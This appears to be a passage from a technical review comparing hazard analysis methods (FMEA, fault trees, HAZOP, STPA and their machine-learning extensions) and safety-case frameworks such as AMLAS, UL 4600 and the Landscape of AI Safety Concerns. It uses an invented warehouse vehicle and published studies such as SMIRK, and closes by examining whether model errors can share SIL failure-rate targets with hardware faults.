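Developers can use many methods for a required hazard analysis, and their choice affects what they find. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, describes 15 methods and includes AI models in the software to analyse. The methods include FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA, all of which Abbaspour and colleagues list as applicable to AI models. But a method can let analysts record a cause, such as a gap in the training data, without helping them find it.

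### FMEA starts from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a system's parts or functions and the ways each can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, they record the effect, the cause and the controls that would detect it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used a common version in *Beyond the ML Model*, which scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detection from 1 to 10. Multiplying the scores gives a priority number, so a failure scored 9, 3 and 6 gets 162 out of a possible 1,000. Other versions, such as the one in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), combine only probability and severity.

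Analysts can easily find the welded relay, the worn brake and the failed camera by working through the warehouse vehicle's parts list. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), a design FMEA can only give hints about how the system fails and does not cover effects on the surroundings. Analysts therefore have to trace the consequences further themselves.

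An FMEA table can include a row for the trained model, with "misses a person" as a failure mode. The method doesn't lead analysts from that row to the training data, so they must already know that a model may fail on postures missing from that data. Analysts using FMEA also usually examine one failure at a time, so the method is weak on combinations of failures. VDA considers the current version of FMEA limited for software risks and warns that existing analyses can miss risks when analysts fail to identify operating conditions or interfaces. Many AI-specific causes of failure arise in those conditions and interfaces.

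### Fault trees start from the accident

In fault tree analysis, analysts put the accident at the top and work down to its causes. They join causes with OR if any one of them is enough, and with AND if all of them have to be present.

Suppose the top event of a fault tree is "vehicle hits a person in its path". An OR gate below it joins three causes, which are a weak brake, a motor that keeps its power and a missing stop command. The motor keeps its power only if both of its relays weld shut, so an AND gate joins those two failures. The tree therefore shows that one welded relay cannot cause the accident, but one missed detection can, because the stop command is then never sent.

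A fault tree can also express a functional insufficiency. An analyst can use an AND gate below "missing stop command" to join "training data contain no crouching people" and "a worker crouches in the path". ISO 21448 pairs a dormant weakness with a triggering condition in the same way. But an analyst will draw that branch only after suspecting that crouching is a problem. Otherwise the branch ends in a general entry such as "learning problem", and the data team cannot tell from it what to collect.

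### HAZOP starts from deviations

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, such as the transfer of images from the camera to the model. They combine an attribute of each node with guide words such as "no", "less", "late" and "part of", and consider whether the deviation could be dangerous. They can trace "no image" to a broken cable, "late image" to an overloaded processor and "part of image" to a damaged sensor.

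The guide words work well on equipment because the team knows what the equipment should do. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) explains that HAZOP assumes problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. If the designers never considered crouching workers, a model that misses those workers does not deviate from the written design intent. The team may still arrive at "no detection", but it must work out the cause from its own knowledge of machine learning.

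### STPA starts from unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in a given situation.

Analysts first define the accidents and hazards. They then draw the control structure, which contains the controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

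- The controller does not give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It ends too soon or lasts too long.

For each unsafe control action, analysts look for causal scenarios, which explain how it could come about, and derive safety requirements from them.

In the warehouse, the camera model and the stop logic together form the controller, and the camera images are its feedback. The first item on the list gives the unsafe control action "stop not commanded when a person is ahead". Three invented scenarios show how different the causes of this action can be.

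One hardware cause is an image link that freezes and keeps delivering its last picture, which shows an empty aisle. The model processes the picture correctly and detects nobody. A monitor that checks only whether images arrive will not detect the freeze, so the analysts require the camera to number its images and the vehicle to stop if the number doesn't change within 100 milliseconds.

With a data cause, the images are current and sharp, but the system misses a crouching worker because the training set contained no crouching people. The analysts require the data team to collect images of crouching people at every relevant distance, and to show before release that the system reaches a minimum detection rate on separate test images.

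A hazard can come from an interaction between a hardware fault and a gap in the model's training. Suppose the camera's bracket works loose and the camera tilts downwards. At the distance where the vehicle must start braking, only a worker's legs are in view. The model doesn't recognise a pair of legs as a person because all its training images came from a level camera. The camera passes its electrical self-test, and the model passes its tests on the original images. As with the dirty lens, the vehicle has to stop before the tilt exceeds what the AI team has tested.

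The frozen link is the easiest of the three to find, because the diagram has an arrow for the images and analysts routinely consider how feedback can be wrong. The diagram also shows them the model as a possible source of error, but only someone who knows how models learn is likely to think of crouching workers. The tilted camera is the hardest to find, because a diagram of the vehicle in operation doesn't include the camera that took the training images, so nothing in it prompts analysts to compare the two cameras.

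### Extending the search to training

Engineers have adapted three of the methods to cover the work that produces a model. A process FMEA has rows for steps of work instead of parts. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies this to a clinical workflow that includes an AI system. On the first pass, the analysts ignore existing quality checks so that these don't bias the search. The paper stresses that the hospital needs its own AI expertise, because the scores are expert judgements.

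Rismani and colleagues came close to a process FMEA of offline training when they analysed data preparation for a text-to-image model. They took six filtering steps from the public description of one such model, Parti, and considered how each could go wrong. Of the 22 failure modes they found, six were filters that did nothing, six were filters that removed too little and six were filters that removed too much. The other four were unintended effects. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign languages might also delete new English words that particular social groups use.

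The analysis began with existing datasets and left out how people had collected them. If the warehouse team also started there, its analysis would omit the data collection that missed the crouching workers. The team would also need rows for the training itself. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which proposes changes to ISO 26262, lists four types of fault to look for in training: differences between the training and operating environments, gradual change in the world, a loss function that does not account for safety, and overfitting. Its example of the first is a camera that points in a different direction on the vehicle than it did during data collection.

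Qi and colleagues developed a version of HAZOP called HILLS and tried it on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. HILLS has three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle (from data collection to deployment) and the inside of the model. The researchers redefined some of HAZOP's guide words and added others. The warehouse examples in this table are invented.

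| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Less (redefined) | A smaller amount of data | Few images from the night shift |
| Wrong | A wrong setting or value | A worker labelled as a pallet |
| Invalid | Data that may conflict with other components | Images in a colour format the model doesn't expect |
| Incomplete | Incomplete data | Images with the lower half missing |
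| Perturbed | Data changed by an attacker | Altered images planted in the training set |
| Incapable | Data that nobody can label | A worker too blurred to outline |

With these guide words, the analysis of the underwater vehicle produced causes of both kinds, including hardware breakdown and labelling mistakes. It also produced a mismatch between the hardware and the machine learning that gives the vehicle a wrong position. The suggested remedy is a common clock for data and results. But with a guide word like "less data", the team still has to work out which data are missing. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may choose different guide words for the same cause, which makes it hard to link a training mistake to a hazard in the water.

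DeepSTPA, from a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, is the corresponding extension of STPA. It adds the developers and the stages of machine learning to the control structure, and divides the model into its layers. Qi and colleagues applied it to an emergency brake that learns by trial and error in simulation. One unsafe control action is a developer writing a reward function that omits a secondary goal. The trained model then performs poorly and may send the wrong braking signal. Another is a setting in one of the network's layers that makes it extract too little information from its input.

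As Qi and colleagues point out, the original STPA can identify such development mistakes only if analysts model the lifecycle, but the method already allows them to do so. Rismani and colleagues followed the standard steps and included the teams that prepared the training data as controllers in the control structure. DeepSTPA's main contribution is therefore to require lifecycle modelling, which was optional in the original method.

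### Comparisons on real systems

Rismani and colleagues made the most informative comparison, applying both FMEA and STPA to the image generator. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry specialists. One lead analyst then did all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, and three co-authors commented on drafts.

| Part analysed | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
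|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47, but this does not mean the methods are equally good, because failure modes and unsafe control actions are different units and the lists are deliberately incomplete. For example, the STPA of data preparation covered only four of the six control actions in the diagram.

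The findings are more useful than the totals. Both methods identified the filter that deletes new English words. FMEA covered individual steps thoroughly, while STPA also found problems between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements delivers its filtering rules too late for the product team to use them. In another, the product team never sees the results from the filter on finished images, so it may set the model's limits wrongly.

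The same person did both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they had no list of known causes for counting what each method missed. The study also examined social and ethical risks as well as performance, and none of the three parts was a hardware system. It therefore shows that both methods can find causes in data and organisation, but it doesn't show that either method finds both equipment faults and AI causes.

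The comparison of STPA with DeepSTPA is weaker evidence. Qi and colleagues' baseline was an existing STPA of a minimal emergency brake with sensors, a controller and actuators. They rated STPA as partly identifying the hazards and DeepSTPA as doing so comprehensively, but also rated DeepSTPA as more costly and difficult. They invented DeepSTPA and rated it themselves, without independent analysts or a count of causes. They call the result unsurprising, since a larger diagram contains more commands to examine. They also cite an earlier comparison by Sun, Li and Zio for the view that HAZOP is easier to carry out and communicate than STPA, but ease of use is weak evidence of how many causes a team will find.

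There is little controlled evidence. None of these studies comes close to a convincing experiment, which would randomly assign engineers to the four methods, give them the same machine with known faults in its equipment, data and interfaces, and count the faults each group found.

### The case for system-level methods

Without such an experiment, the choice of method rests mainly on argument. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI developers have borrowed the wrong tools and often treat a system as safe if it does what its designers intend. But an intended function can itself cause harm, so analysts have to look for harm separately.

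Khlaaf then objects to FMEA and fault trees, because engineers developed them for hardware parts that fail at random and at known rates. Software failures are systematic, and some emerge from the system as a whole rather than from any one part. Threat modelling from cybersecurity is no substitute, because it aims to protect the system from outside threats, not to prevent the system from harming its surroundings. Khlaaf recommends starting from a system-level framework, the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, and adding techniques such as STPA and safety cases.

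These methods are hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have too many possible uses to assess at once. Khlaaf proposes defining the operating domain first, under five headings: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets. Assessors go through every category, even those where they see no risk, and record the hazards that arise from combinations. One sample entry is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data represent some groups poorly. In another, a calculation in a self-driving car produces an invalid number, which becomes the speed limit and makes the car accelerate out of control. The table lists both training data and source code as routes by which harm can arise, so it prompts assessors to look for both kinds of cause.

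Khlaaf's objection to FMEA is too broad. Analysts need random failure rates to calculate probabilities, but not to search for causes. Rismani and colleagues used FMEA to find systematic problems, such as wrongly set filter thresholds, without any failure statistics. The objection is stronger for failures that emerge from several parts together, since FMEA examines one part at a time. Khlaaf still allows FMEA for hardware components within the wider assessment. The proposed table is also untested. The paper contains three sample entries and no trial with assessors, and it gives no method for estimating the likelihood of an AI hazard.

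### Why the ability to express a cause isn't enough

Abbaspour and colleagues describe STPA as a method that addresses both functional safety and SOTIF. An analyst can use it to write down both kinds of cause, as in the three warehouse scenarios. The best available evidence on whether analysts do so is a 2023 survey by Qi and colleagues, which collected 31 papers from 2015 to 2023 that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. According to the survey's table, only two of the papers modelled the development process, and the other 29 covered operation alone.

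An analyst who models only the system's operation may still mention training data in a causal scenario, so the 29 teams did not necessarily miss every data cause. Published case studies may also differ from what companies do internally. But if a method's ability to express a cause were enough for analysts to find it, far more than two of these papers should have included the process in which many AI causes arise.

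One likely reason is the amount of work involved. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and adding the training process makes the diagram larger. Another likely reason is that teams may lack the necessary knowledge. Qi and colleagues say that even with DeepSTPA, a more complete list of scenarios for their emergency brake would need specialists in that type of learning. A team of experienced machine-safety engineers could follow any of the four methods correctly and still produce an analysis with no entry for crouching workers.

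An assessor filling in a coverage table should therefore grade a method by what it requires analysts to examine. Plain STPA gets grade 0 for missing training data because none of its steps refers to data. A company could raise this to grade 2 with a procedure that requires analysts to put data collection and training on the control diagram, include a machine-learning engineer on the team, and compare the finished analysis with a published list of AI causes. For grade 3, the procedure would also need a criterion for when the search is good enough. For example, it could require every entry on the list to have either a causal scenario with a tested countermeasure or a documented reason for leaving it out.

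## Do safety-case methods cover both?

Once developers have found the causes of harm, they use a safety case to argue from evidence that the finished system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS and the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns help them build the part of the argument about a trained model. UL 4600 covers a whole autonomous vehicle, including its relays and brakes, but gives less help with producing the evidence.

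### AMLAS takes the model's safety requirements as given

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides work on a model into six stages. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template for one part of the safety argument and attach their evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for avoiding pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator.

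| Stage | What developers do under AMLAS | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Identify the system safety requirements that the model has to help meet | Started from one requirement: brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them into measurable demands on performance and robustness | Set limits on missed pedestrians, false detections and position errors, among others |
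| 3. Data | Specify and collect relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data, in separate sets for development, internal tests and verification | Generated 5,028 simulated scenes with eight human figures and five geometric shapes |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, record the design choices and run internal tests | Trained an image network on three of the figures |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test the model on data its developers have not seen | Had engineers from another company test it on three other figures |
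| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model, test the whole system and monitor assumptions in operation | Ran the complete system through 38 scenarios, then repeated them with small random changes |

Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume in the AMLAS argument that the safety requirements allocated to the model are correct, and leave the justification to the safety case for the whole system. They also expect domain experts or regulations to set the acceptable level of risk, and warn against using AMLAS on its own. If the warehouse vehicle needs three metres to stop but its designers only require the model to detect people at two metres, the vehicle would still hit people even with a flawless AMLAS case.

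The method covers some causes that involve hardware. Developers have to consider how the model copes with sensor failures and whether the computer is fast enough to run it, so SMIRK's data requirements call for examples that reflect the effects of system failures. But the scripts that generated the images varied only the figure or shape and its movement and position, and the operating domain excludes dirt on the sensors. An assessor would therefore find no data that meets this requirement.

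On the scale from 0 to 3, AMLAS gets grade 3 for unrepresentative training data because it requires developers to set criteria and collect evidence. It gets grade 0 for a welded relay, which is outside its scope.

### What the SMIRK tests found

SMIRK's radar first detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If this is less than four seconds, a neural network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

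The anomaly check is there because braking for no reason is also dangerous. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could often make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but would have no chance to counteract unnecessary emergency braking. The independent testers used 208,884 images, with these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
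| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produces too many false detections. The anomaly check solves this problem but raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, but they compared the result in the last row with a limit of 3 per cent. Their written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences must be free of repeated misses, which allows only 1 per cent, so the complete component fails the requirement as written.

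The published counts also show that 2,546 of the 2,762 pedestrians missed only because of the anomaly check are images of the same figure, a male construction worker. The network had learned from two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. It still recognised the construction worker in nearly every image, but the anomaly check then rejected many of these correct detections. If the three test figures appear about equally often within 50 metres of the car, SMIRK misses the construction worker in roughly 8 per cent of his images at that range. This exceeds the 7 per cent limit, although the average across all pedestrians is 3.2 per cent. Borg and colleagues calculated separate results for children, which are within the limits.

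In the tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians but still hit the pedestrian in two. One pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 kilometres an hour, and the other started 15 metres away. The network met its requirements in both cases. The system's safety case has to address whether such collisions are acceptable, and SMIRK's system requirement sets no limit on how often they may happen.

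The 93 per cent limit has a similar weakness. Borg and colleagues took it from an illustrative example in AMLAS and confirmed it in a feasibility analysis and system tests. Without a risk target for the vehicle, tests showing that a network reaches 93 per cent can't establish that the remaining errors are tolerable. The requirements also cover only upright people, so a SMIRK-style safety case for the warehouse vehicle could be complete without mentioning the crouching worker.

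York has since published guidance, called SACE, for the level above. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages in which engineers consider the whole system in its environment. Developers who use it with AMLAS can justify the requirements that AMLAS takes as given.

### AMLAS for models that learn by trial and error

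In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. It collects its own experience instead of learning from a labelled dataset, so AMLAS's rules for datasets do not fit. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS into AMLAS-RL, which replaces the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The requirements for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy now apply largely to the simulator in which the model trains.

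Developers also record the reward function, the formula that scores the model's actions, because a poorly chosen one can lead to reward hacking. After deployment, the error log has to cover sequences of events, because an action that looks harmless on its own may lead to harm later. AMLAS-RL keeps the scoping stage from AMLAS, so it also relies on someone else to allocate the right requirements.

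Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its destination before running out of energy on at least 60 per cent of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones, and collide on at most 10 per cent of trips. The verification team ran 500 trips from random positions and 250 that began close to an obstacle.

| Result | Random start | Start near the obstacle |
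|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the destination | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in danger zones | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Trips with a collision | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but missed two of them in targeted trials that started it near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise revisiting the training and testing plans.

Even the random trials provide weaker evidence than they seem to. The success rate over 500 trips has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the true rate could be below 60 per cent. The time limit applies to each trip, but the table reports an average of 15.5 steps, which doesn't rule out individual trips far above 20. An assessor should therefore check whether each test measures what the requirement states, because all of AMLAS-RL's stages can be completed even if the tests don't.

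### One row from the driverless train

AMLAS tells developers to write requirements for the model but, unlike the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, doesn't start from a list of known weaknesses. In the Landscape, Schnitzer and colleagues combine a list of concerns with metrics and mitigation measures for each one, the lifecycle stage at which to apply them, and verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or doesn't meet. Developers remove the concerns that don't apply to their system and break down the rest until they can measure them. They then test and correct the system until it meets every requirement.

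The train's track detector marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. One concern is inaccurate labels in the training data, since one annotator might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track structure. Schnitzer and colleagues consider consistent mistakes more dangerous than random ones, because the network may learn them as a pattern.

One row of their table deals with how much such mistakes matter:

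- **Concern:** inaccurate data labels.
- **Lifecycle stage:** data collection and preparation.
- **Goal:** check the labels and determine their effect on the model.
- **Verifiable requirement:** wrong labels change the model's performance by no more than a threshold set in advance.
- **Method:** label sensitivity analysis.

For the analysis, engineers train one copy of the detector on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted labels. They test both copies on the same correctly labelled images. Each copy's score is the area where the predicted track and the true track overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect prediction scores 1. In an invented example, if the copies score 0.91 and 0.89 and the threshold for the difference is 0.03, the detector meets the requirement.

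The result applies to the detector on the train only if the engineers trained it in the same way as the two copies and the deliberate mistakes resemble the real ones. If the engineers shift the outlines at random, but the annotators have consistently left out track in deep shadow, the detector would learn to overlook shaded track and still pass the analysis. Other rows reduce this danger by requiring that people inspect a set share of the labels and that software flag suspicious ones.

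SMIRK's developers could reasonably train and test it only on simulated images because it never leaves the simulator. The Landscape would also raise a concern about doing this for a model that will work in the real world. For such a model, Schnitzer and colleagues propose comparing both its performance and the activity of its artificial neurons on real and synthetic images, since a model may score equally well on both kinds of image while processing them differently.

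None of this covers a failed brake valve on the train. Schnitzer and colleagues note that a safety case typically covers both systematic issues and faults described by probabilities, but they concentrate on the systematic issues. The Landscape therefore has the same one-sided coverage as AMLAS, with grade 3 for many AI causes and grade 0 for random hardware failures.

### Does the absence of known concerns make a system safe?

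The Landscape's central premise is that developers support a safety case by showing the absence of AI safety concerns. Most of the evidence can't establish absence. No detector is perfectly robust, so a test in fog can show only that performance stays above a threshold. The train's robustness requirement also treats each condition separately. Fog and a dirty lens might each reduce the detector's performance only slightly but together make it lose the track, and the engineers would notice only if they had listed the combination as a separate condition.

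A system can also be safe while a concern is present. If a laser scanner reliably stops the warehouse vehicle, the camera model's poor performance in dim light may cause delays but no injuries. The absence of concerns is therefore neither sufficient for safety nor always necessary. Schnitzer and colleagues accept part of this criticism, warning that fixed thresholds for a component can create false confidence about the system. They also propose searching for unknown conditions that degrade the model, which helps find gaps in the list but can't show that none remain.

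The premise is easier to defend if one treats each concern as a reason to doubt the safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method called Assurance 2.0, where such a reason is called a defeater. Developers either answer a defeater with evidence or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuting defeaters removes known reasons to think a train is unsafe, but it doesn't prove that the train is safe.

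This also connects the argument about the model to the argument about the system. When the AI team can't show that the detector works in fog, the concern stays in the safety case as an open objection. The system team then has to add another sensor, restrict operation in fog or justify the remaining risk. Under the Landscape alone, the same result is a failed row, and the AI team may try to fix it by adjusting the model when changing the train would work better.

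Chen and colleagues add a scheme for finding the claims and objections. They divide the development of a self-driving vehicle into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release, then examine each phase under six headings from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The scheme covers hardware and AI in the same argument. The claim that it is complete is doubtful, though, because a team can consider all six headings and still not think of crouching workers. Chen and colleagues also want the claims to be mutually exclusive, which works better for causes that belong to one team than for causes that belong to two. For example, the warehouse camera that tilts away from the angle of its training images is a problem of both machine and measurement.

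### UL 4600 asks for reasons when developers leave something out

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products that the American organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that covers the whole vehicle and whatever its safety depends on, including maintenance. It lists the topics developers have to consider, from hardware faults and sensor limitations to training data, software tools and pedestrian behaviour. Developers choose their own methods, so they can use ISO 26262 for the electronics and AMLAS for the model.

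Under the standard, whether developers can omit a prompt depends on its importance. They must address every mandatory prompt. They can omit a required prompt only if it cannot apply to their product, for example if it concerns machine learning and the vehicle contains none. They can omit a highly recommended prompt if they record the reason, and recommended prompts are optional.

For most topics, developers therefore have to provide either an argument or a reason for leaving the topic out. If a safety case doesn't mention corrupted memory, the assessor can point to the prompt and ask for one or the other. AMLAS and the Landscape also require developers to justify what they exclude, but only for the model. UL 4600 extends this requirement to the places where hardware and AI interact. It earns at least grade 2 for both the welded relay and the missing training data.

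UL 4600's prompts cover many topics but don't specify how to produce good evidence about them. The standard sets no universal pass mark for a pedestrian detector, for example, so two companies could answer the same prompt with very different amounts of testing. It requires independent assessment, so a lot depends on whether the assessors can tell a strong argument from a weak one. The prompts also cover only what somebody has already thought of, so they could have gaps, as could the lists of AI causes.

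UL 4600 is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not apply to SMIRK, which assists a driver. Developers of many current products would have to borrow the standard's approach voluntarily.

### What happens to the evidence when the model or the world changes

Each test result in a safety case describes one version of a model under particular conditions. Drift changes those conditions, so the old results, though still correct, may be weak evidence of current performance. Retraining and fine-tuning replace the tested version.

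The relays' failure records remain valid after retraining, as do the labelling guidelines if annotators continue to follow them. But retraining invalidates detection rates, robustness results and settings derived from the old model. SMIRK, for example, accepts a detection only if the network's confidence is at least 0.448. The developers chose this value to keep false detections low on a particular set of images, and a retrained network might produce far more false detections at the same setting. A larger network may also need more time for each image, which would invalidate the evidence that the computer is fast enough.

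Retraining can use up the test data as well. The obvious way to fix SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker is to add him to the training images, but then he could no longer be used to test how SMIRK handles an unfamiliar person. The simulator's catalogue has only eight human figures, and the team has already used all of them for development, internal testing or verification. A fair test of the new version would need new figures, because AMLAS requires verification data that the developers have not seen.

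AMLAS also requires developers to monitor the assumptions behind the safety case while the system is in use, and to plan what happens if one fails. In one of its examples, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing incoming data with the training data to detect other changes. SMIRK's anomaly detector could do this. Letting it veto braking was dangerous, but using it as an alarm would have alerted the developers that construction workers look different from the training data. It would be much less useful against concept drift, such as a change in what the yellow floor line means, because the images would still resemble the training data.

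Each time developers update the model, they must repeat AMLAS's deployment stage, including the tests of the complete system. If they have retrained the model, they also need new results from the learning and verification stages, because the deployment argument depends on those results. This is practical for occasional updates but not for a model that keeps learning in operation, a case that Chen and colleagues say AMLAS does not fully address.

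The Landscape lists data drift as a concern after deployment. Its verifiable requirements are convenient after retraining because the team can repeat the same checks against the same thresholds. It is less clear what should prompt the team to repeat them. The ten rows that Schnitzer and colleagues published for the train all concern data preparation or modelling, so none specifies a trigger that would arise during operation. A project team would have to add one, such as a fall in the detector's score on a monthly sample of newly labelled images.

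UL 4600 requires developers to keep the safety case up to date throughout the product's life. They define safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For the warehouse vehicle, an indicator could be the number of times per 1,000 hours that a laser scanner stops the vehicle because the camera model missed someone. If the number doubles, the claim about the model's detection rate is in doubt even though nobody has been hurt. The indicator doesn't identify the cause, which could be new work clothes that the model fails to recognise or a loose bracket that has tilted the camera. The AI and hardware teams therefore have to investigate together. Retraining the model before checking the bracket could hide the fault.

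## Can hardware failures and model errors share one numerical target?

A welded relay and a missed detection both count as dangerous failures of the warehouse vehicle's stop function. Simple arithmetic can divide one limit, such as one dangerous failure per million hours, between the two causes. However, engineers disagree about whether a failure rate is meaningful for a model, and evidence that the rate is low is hard to get.

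### The targets for SIL 1 to 4

IEC 61508 has two target measures for each SIL. If a safety function has to act no more than once a year, the target is the average probability that it fails when called upon. If it acts more often or continuously, the target is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Werling and colleagues reproduce the bands:

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
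|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The vehicle stops for people many times a day, so the hourly column applies. At SIL 2, its stop function must average fewer than 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour, or one in 114 years of continuous operation. For SIL 4, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives a rate of one failure in 100,000 years. That is roughly the strictest rate in the SIL 4 band, which allows up to one failure in about 11,000 years. According to the paper, railways don't currently use AI for tasks that require such levels, such as detecting obstacles on the track.

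### Can a model have a failure rate?

IEC 61508 assigns rates to random hardware failures but relies on rigorous development methods to avoid systematic ones, including all software failures. Khlaaf doubts that these methods are enough for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. If development methods can't provide enough assurance, a measured failure rate looks like the obvious substitute.

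Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject such rates for software in general. Programs don't corrode or suffer fatigue, and a long record of success may mean little. One of their example programs has a counter that can't go above 65,535, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

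The opposing view is that the randomness comes from the program's surroundings. Ladkin and Littlewood, in a 2016 paper that Daniels and Tudor quote, accept that a program which fails in certain circumstances will always fail when they recur, but nobody knows when they will recur. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that Daniels and Tudor's examples break the conditions for the statistical model they attack. A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time, and a program that counts towards its own failure does not meet those conditions. Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, also defend the use of probability.

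Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the second view to trained models in aircraft. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so its errors are systematic. Its probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in operation, and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 otherwise.

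Suppose the camera model detects every upright worker and misses every crouching one. In a warehouse where workers crouch in one out of 1,000 encounters, its miss probability is 0.001. In another, where they crouch in one out of 50, it is 0.02. The probability depends on both the model and its operating domain, so a supplier can't quote it for the model alone. A relay's failure rate also depends on load and temperature, but engineers know these influences and can measure them.

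Pai puts the model's failure probability into a fault tree beside random hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice. This is defensible if the developers know how often each kind of input occurs, but Daniels and Tudor's objection remains serious if they don't. For instance, a test from April to October includes no workers in hooded winter coats, much as four years of operation can include no leap day.

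### The warehouse vehicle in numbers

If the vehicle has to stop for a person 10 times an hour and its model misses the person in one of every 1,000 encounters, dangerous misses occur at a rate of 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 an hour, or once every 100 hours. That rate is 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 2.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, give a formula for the performance the model would need. They take it from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for sensors that protect people. The probability P of a safe output has to satisfy

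P > 1 − L/D

where L is the permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of times per hour that the function has to act. With L = 0.000001 and D = 10, the model may miss at most one person in 10 million.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) likewise holds that an image classifier in a safety-critical system has a maximum failure rate, and discusses a classifier that fails once in 100 million images. At 10 images a second, that is one failure about every 2,800 hours, which is too many even for SIL 1. A failure rate per image therefore has to be converted to a rate per hour before it is compared with a SIL.

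The designers might add a second detector as a monitor, so that the vehicle stops if either one detects a person. If the monitor also misses one person in 1,000, and its misses are independent of the model's, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. The rate falls to 0.00001 an hour, which is still 10 times the SIL 2 limit.

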